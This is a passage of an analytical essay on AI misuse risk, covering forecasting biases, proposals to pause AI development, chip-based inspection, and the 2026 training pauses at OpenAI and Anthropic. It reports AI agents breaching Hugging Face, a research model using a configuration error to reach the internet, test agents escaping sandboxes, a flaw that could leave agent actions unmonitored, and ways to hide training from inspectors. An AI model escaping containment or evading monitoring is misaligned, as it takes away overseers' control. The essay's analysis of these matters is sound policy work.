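A median can also understate what a group believes on average. Suppose five forecasters give 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%, but the largest answers raise the mean to about 1.3%. The biological studies report medians and the Delphi study reports means, which is another reason not to compare their percentages directly. The mean is better for estimating expected deaths if the forecasters are equally credible, but one badly calibrated person can distort it.

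In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts in biological risk generally gave higher chances of catastrophe than superforecasters did, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* by Williams. For natural pathogens, however, the superforecasters' median was slightly higher, at 1% compared with the experts' 0.85%. The experts' estimates may generally be higher because people who already worry about a danger choose to work on it, but the experts may also know something the superforecasters don't.

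The Delphi study was especially vulnerable to this problem because some participants nominated themselves and all rated only risks in their own fields. Panel member Stephen Casper also co-wrote the Belfer Center's pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism. He is a reasonable person to ask, but his estimate and that paper are not independent evidence.

Informal predictions by people in the industry are weaker still. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* relays an Axios report from October 2026 that many insiders expect a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack, within six to twelve months. This prediction can be checked soon, but the report does not give the number of insiders or their probabilities. Amodei has warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, an idea that Greg Notch of the security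 company Expel called "far-fetched".

Forecasters have also misjudged AI, underestimating how soon models would pass tests and overestimating how much those models would help a beginner in a laboratory. They expected AI to match the best virologists years later than it did, and the worm survey's dates already look too late. Before the bench trial, the 77 forecasters' median prediction was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists predicted 40% and superforecasters 16%, so knowing the field did not make the predictions more accurate.

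Faster progress brings dangerous abilities sooner, while less practical help reduces the harm they do, so these errors don't simply cancel out. Both errors affect the estimates of absolute risk more than the estimated effect of safeguards. If experts put the risk ten times too high both with and without safeguards, the correct figures would be 0.125% instead of 1.25% without them and 0.04% instead of 0.4% with them, but the reduction would still be 68%. That reduction would be wrong if experts misjudged how well the safeguards work, and no trial has yet tested closed models and DNA screening together.

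## Proposals to slow or stop development, and the pauses of 2026

Any estimate of how many deaths a halt would prevent depends on whether the halt holds. Premise 5 of the case for a halt is that governments can enforce one and that it would prevent the harm. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training for days or weeks, so a single company can do this. Nobody has tried to stop every developer at once, and neither the US nor the Chinese government is asking for that. Even a halt that held would probably reduce the risk from biological weapons more than the risk from cyberattacks, because criminals already have models that can break into badly defended networks.

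### What each proposal would stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no major developer paused. PauseAI, a campaign group founded that year, wants a treaty to stop training of the most powerful general-purpose models until developers can show that the models are safe. In 2025 the institute published a short statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories at the time.

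The most detailed plan is a draft international agreement from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that fears superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans research into more dangerous capabilities. People could keep using today's safe applications.

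Staff at the AI companies asked for much less in July 2026. Their petition, "Pacing the Frontier", says the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the petition does not call for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and reads the request as preparation for a slowdown that governments might want later.

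In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that companies must slow down now. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law to control its pace instead.

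UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* describes that law. Companies would assess the risks before each new round of training, before using a model internally and before selling it. A regulator could block the release of a model that testers found too dangerous. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. The law could also cap the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, or forbid them to train or deploy models above a given level of ability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option and would let the regulator set the levels.

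| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Not specified, but the pause had to be verifiable |
| PauseAI | Training the most powerful general-purpose models | Until developers can show they are safe | An international agency |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not specified |
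| MIRI draft agreement | Large training runs and dangerous research | Until development can proceed without catastrophic risk | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Nothing yet | Not specified | Tools still to be developed |
| Amodei, 2026 | Work on very capable models that lack matching safeguards | Until the safeguards are ready | A regulator, licensed auditors and embedded evaluators |

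Only the first four are proposals for a halt in the ordinary sense, and the halt proposed in the 2023 letter was short. Amodei proposes a slowdown that includes a conditional pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also distinguishes slowing from stopping. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'", he wrote in September, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Industry leaders' support for pacing is therefore not evidence that they would accept a halt.

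### How much of the case is about misuse

These proposals rest mostly on the fear of losing control of AI. The 2023 letter asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and also raised concerns about propaganda and jobs. MIRI's draft lists misuse by malicious actors among its reasons, but it focuses on the danger that a superintelligence would act against everyone. PauseAI cites both misuse and loss of control. Amodei names cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI, but he changed his mind because of two developments in which nobody misused a model: AI's growing part in building its successors and the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

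This affects how well the proposals would work against terrorists and criminals. The 2025 statement would not necessarily forbid a model that can help a trained biologist make a pathogen, because such a model need not outperform people at almost everything. The waiting period in Amodei's law would keep a company's researchers from using a new model to build the next one, but would not by itself stop a customer from using that model to attack a bank.

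OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposes evolving limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each threshold. OpenAI suggests tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, UA.News reports. Even if they all calculated it the same way, it would be a crude guide to misuse, since two models that predict text equally well can differ in how well they answer questions about viruses.

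The rule Amodei prefers fits misuse best, because a regulator could tie it to a particular dangerous ability. If tests showed that a model could help novices make a virus, the developer would have to stop until its safeguards were good enough. But on misuse itself, Amodei firmly favors safeguards. He writes that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. This is a fair description of closed models, but it gives little reassurance about open-weight ones.

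### How inspectors would check

A government that agrees to stop training large models will want to know that its rivals have stopped too. Most plans for checking this rely on advanced chips, because only a few companies can make them and a frontier model needs a great many. Inspectors would work roughly as follows:

1. They record each new chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to its buyer. Owners declare the chips they already have, and inspectors compare the declarations with sales records.
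2. Owners keep their chips in declared data centres. A large undeclared one is hard to hide, because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling and is often visible from space.
3. Inspectors find out what the chips are doing. They can read logs, measure the traffic between chips, or repeat a sample of the calculations to see whether the results match what the owner declared.
4. Intelligence agencies look for missing chips and secret sites, and the agreement protects employees who report violations.
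5. Governments impose penalties on anyone they catch, starting with a ban on further chip sales.

The third step is the hardest. Training a large model has traditionally kept thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while serving customers involves many small, mostly independent jobs. Inspectors can measure that difference. But developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and the attempts look a lot like ordinary use. A developer could therefore hide some training among its customers' requests.

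Embedded evaluators could help here, because they can ask staff what a job is for and read internal plans. Amodei says they would make promises about pacing verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. China and the United States would have stronger reasons than two companies to keep inspectors away from such secrets.

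Inspecting chips also becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Suppose an agreement forbids using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a model, but exempts owners of 16 or fewer advanced chips from inspection. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, one chip would take about 79 years to reach the limit, and 16 would take about five. The exemption therefore looks safe, but only as long as a dangerous model takes that many calculations to train.

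Now suppose that better algorithms cut the computing needed for any given ability to a third each year.

| Years after signing | Calculations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 uninspected chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | About 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | About 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | About 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days |

After three years, the owner of a cluster too small to be inspected could train a model in about two months that would once have taken five years. A large cluster running just under the legal limit could train a model that would have needed 27 times that limit when governments signed. Inspectors could lower both limits every year, but eventually they would be inspecting university departments and hospitals. Toner's comparison with uranium reflects this difficulty.

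MIRI's draft tries to solve the problem by restricting research as well as chips. That might work for large laboratories, whose staff governments can identify. But a few researchers with a new idea are harder to find than a data centre, and banning its publication would mean censoring science that has many harmless uses.

But the table may be too pessimistic. Researchers need chips to test whether an algorithm works at scale, so a limit on computing also slows the discovery of better algorithms. Companies that can no longer train larger models would also have less reason to pay for that research. A halt might last much longer than three years before small clusters undermined it. It would still need constant revision, and nobody can say how long it would remain practical.

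### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The two leading companies stopped some of their work four times between August and December 2026.

| Company and period | Reason | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Security concerns after the Hugging Face breach | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, for two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | OpenAI resumed the work under stronger controls |
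| Anthropic, summer | Its own models' breaches during tests | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks, and outside cyber tests | Anthropic resumed the training after a security review |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited access to the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, from November | A decision to require better security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Due to resume in January at the earliest |

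OpenAI's September pause is the best documented. A research model had used a configuration error to get online. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting training with internet access blocked. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the flaws had let agents move between systems and reach the live internet.

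OpenAI used those 11 days well, and people outside the company benefited too. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software relies on. Its maintainers had corrected the underlying error in February, when nobody knew it created a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI warned them. But outsiders have not confirmed all of OpenAI's repairs. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had found several weaknesses, one of which could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

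Anthropic's delay was different because no accident prompted it. The delay applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Better security for the weights is directly relevant to misuse.

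UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was reassigning more than 100 others. It also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated clusters. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay. He says the pause will last longer if he is still dissatisfied with the company's security in January. Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model for research on more capable ones.

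These pauses show that a company can stop despite competition. OpenAI paused in September even though, according to Altman and his colleagues, the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for its delay. Its shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced it, less than two weeks after the company's stock-market debut. However, a broker began recommending the shares that day and an important share index added them, so the rise does not show that investors like pauses.

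These pauses are much weaker evidence about a worldwide halt. Each company chose what to stop and when to start again. Neither had to give up its position for good, reveal its work to a foreign rival, or trust that a hostile government had paused too. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Four to nine six-week delays would use up that lead if Chinese developers kept working. One short pause is therefore little evidence that a company would accept a long one.

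The pauses also did little to slow capability gains. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, and by 1 December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest cyber range in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took. A halt would have to prevent such improvements, whereas OpenAI's aim in September was to make its own training safer.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's capability thresholds, committed it to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this commitment. Under the new version, the company would no longer necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

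People who trust safeguards rely on developers to wait when those safeguards fall behind, so this change should trouble them as much as it troubles people who want a halt. Developers are under the most pressure not to wait when a rival is close, and the old promise was meant for that situation. Anthropic deserves credit for its delay in November, which went beyond what the new policy seems to require, but it was one of the two leading companies at the time and was in a position to wait.

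Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why promises like this are fragile. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people would both be better off if they cooperated, but each does better by refusing. Anthropic can overtake OpenAI by carrying on if OpenAI pauses, and falls behind by pausing if OpenAI carries on. Both may therefore carry on, although both would prefer that everyone slowed down.

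The model leaves out the fact that the companies face this choice repeatedly and can respond to what the other did last time. *'Gambling with our lives'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the industry has shared standards, and that Altman told his staff OpenAI might slow down together with other laboratories, though some might refuse. Repeated cooperation works best with few participants who can see one another's behaviour. Embedded evaluators would make that behaviour easier to see. A developer that stayed out would still gain from everyone else's restraint, and the temptation to stay out grows as the pause lengthens.

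American competition law is another obstacle, because a court might treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Altman says that companies can start on safety standards without an exemption. He is probably right about shared tests and safety reports, but it is more doubtful that competitors could agree to delay their products without one. A law that imposed the same delay on everyone would avoid the legal risk and much of the dilemma, at least within one country.

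### Washington and Beijing

American officials have shown that they can restrict access to a model. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, Fortune reports. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, because officials judged its abilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Suspension is a powerful remedy for misuse through a closed service, since no one outside the company can use the model. But it affects the use of a model that already exists, and the government has not ordered a company to stop training one.

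President Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown. He responded to Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that asks for internal controls and outside auditors but does not limit the pace of development. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing, with the balance of power in Washington about to shift, so American policy may change while Trump is still president.

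Chinese state media were hostile too. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and exclude China from global governance. This was partly propaganda, but Amodei does want the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China while it asks for China's cooperation. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a slowdown would preserve America's lead, though an American official could answer that the chip controls give China a reason to negotiate.

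The two governments have agreed on smaller things, including a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a continuing dialogue. The channel could help contain an attack and gives officials some practice in exchanging awkward information, but it is a much smaller concession than letting foreign inspectors into data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that even Anthropic, which has said an effective slowdown would probably be good, understates how hard it will be to control the technology.

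Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible is therefore accurate as a description of politics in 2026. Advocates of a halt reply that politics can change quickly after a disaster, and that governments will then need a plan they have already worked out. This is a good reason to develop verification now, which is all the employees' petition asks for. Amodei's other claim, that a pause is undesirable, needs a separate argument. Part of his argument is that authoritarian states would build AI first, and thezvi points out that this objection applies to a pause by America alone. If China stopped as well, Amodei would have to rely on the benefits of AI and on his belief that companies can build it safely. (He says Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that.)

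### What a halt would do about misuse

If politics did change and every large developer stopped, the models that people have already downloaded would keep working, and attackers would get better at using them. They could write better software for running AI agents, combine several models, and buy more computing as prices fell. AISI's tests suggest there is room for improvement, since the strongest model on its first ranges was still making progress when it reached the token limit. An attacker's tools would be more dangerous two years into a halt than on the first day, though probably much less dangerous than if developers had kept releasing new models.

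The size of the reduction depends on where governments set the limit. If they banned only models more capable than the best existing ones, open-weight developers could keep catching up, and people might still be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra by the spring of 2027. A limit on all large training runs, including those behind the frontier, could leave GLM-5.3 or something like it as the best downloadable model for years.

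The second kind of halt would do far more to prevent misuse, because it would keep today's strongest abilities on servers that someone can monitor. It would also be much harder to negotiate. The leading open-weight developers in cyber tests are Chinese, and the Chinese government would have to stop them while American companies kept stronger models that Chinese companies were no longer allowed to match. The United States might offer access to those models, or agree to withdraw them, but its companies would resist either.

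A secret violation of a halt would matter less for misuse than for loss of control. If a superintelligence could escape from any laboratory that built one, a single violation might be catastrophic. But a state that secretly trained a better model would have little reason to publish it or sell it to terrorists, so most criminals would still have only older models. The exception is a state that wants to carry out the attacks itself. A halt with imperfect inspection could still keep new capabilities from most lone attackers and gangs, which strengthens the case for premise 5 for those attackers.

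Defenders would have more time but would lose the help of better models. Which effect is larger depends on what is holding them back.

More time would help software security and DNA screening more than better AI models would. A better model would add to the backlog of software patches waiting to be installed, while a delay would give hospitals and utilities a chance to catch up. The new American DNA screening rules are not yet fully in force, and enforcing them does not require a new model. The case for delay is less clear for vaccines and treatments, because a stronger model might find a useful drug that current ones would miss. Amodei expects AI to be among the best defences against its own misuse, and someone who agrees with him about medicine has a serious reason to oppose a long halt.

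The extra time helps only if somebody uses it. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that Amodei wants companies to use it to improve their operations, their models' alignment, their understanding of how models work, and their tests. This could strengthen safeguards on closed models, but it would not pay for a new controller at a water plant. Many organisations can install a patch in six weeks, but rebuilding a utility's network takes far longer. A slowdown meant to reduce misuse would therefore need public money and deadlines for defenders as well as restrictions on developers.

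Amodei argues that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter made little sense because models were then too primitive to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument looks weaker for defenses that don't depend on studying models. In 2023, a water company could have taken its controllers off the internet, and Congress could have required DNA screening. It is unclear whether they would have done so, given how slowly Washington later replaced its screening framework.

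### Stopping before the danger is clear

Many objections to a halt concern its timing, either that it would come too late or that it would come before anyone has shown it is necessary. Advocates answer that a halt has to come before the dangerous capability appears. They argue that waiting for proof would guarantee it came too late, because no government can recall a model once somebody has published it.

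That reply is strongest in biology. AI has not clearly helped novices with laboratory work, and Anthropic has not found that its models reach its threshold for novel weapons, so there may still be something important to prevent. It is largely too late to prevent ordinary network intrusions, but a halt could still prevent the next step, in which a criminal with little skill can run many complex attacks at once.

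But the same reply could have justified a halt at any time since 2023. Stopping development at GPT-4 would have prevented the AI-assisted attacks of 2026, but also whatever good the later models have done. A rule for halting development has to specify what evidence would be enough to lift the halt, or the halt becomes permanent by default.

A regulator could set the trigger well below the level that people fear, for example by ordering a stop when a certain share of novices can complete harmless laboratory tasks with AI's help. Laboratory trials are too slow for this, however, so the regulator would have to rely on quicker tests using questions and written plans, which have given false alarms before. In 2025, for instance, AI matched the best virologists on a test, but the rise in estimated risk that forecasters had expected did not follow.

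A trigger set that low would sometimes stop development for no good reason. The harm from a false alarm depends on how quickly developers can show the error and resume. A mistaken pause of six weeks would be tolerable, but if a treaty required two rival governments to agree before a ban could be lifted, misreading one test could lead to years of lost medical research. Under MIRI's draft, development would resume only once it could proceed without catastrophic risk, and people who disagree about the danger today would probably disagree about whether that condition had been met.

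Lifting a halt would also carry a risk. Chips would have become cheaper and some algorithms better during the halt, so the first new models might be far stronger than the last ones before it, and defenders would face several years of progress at once. Governments could reduce that risk by raising the limits in small steps, with time between them to test the models and fix any problems found. They would then need the inspectors for as long as any limit remained.
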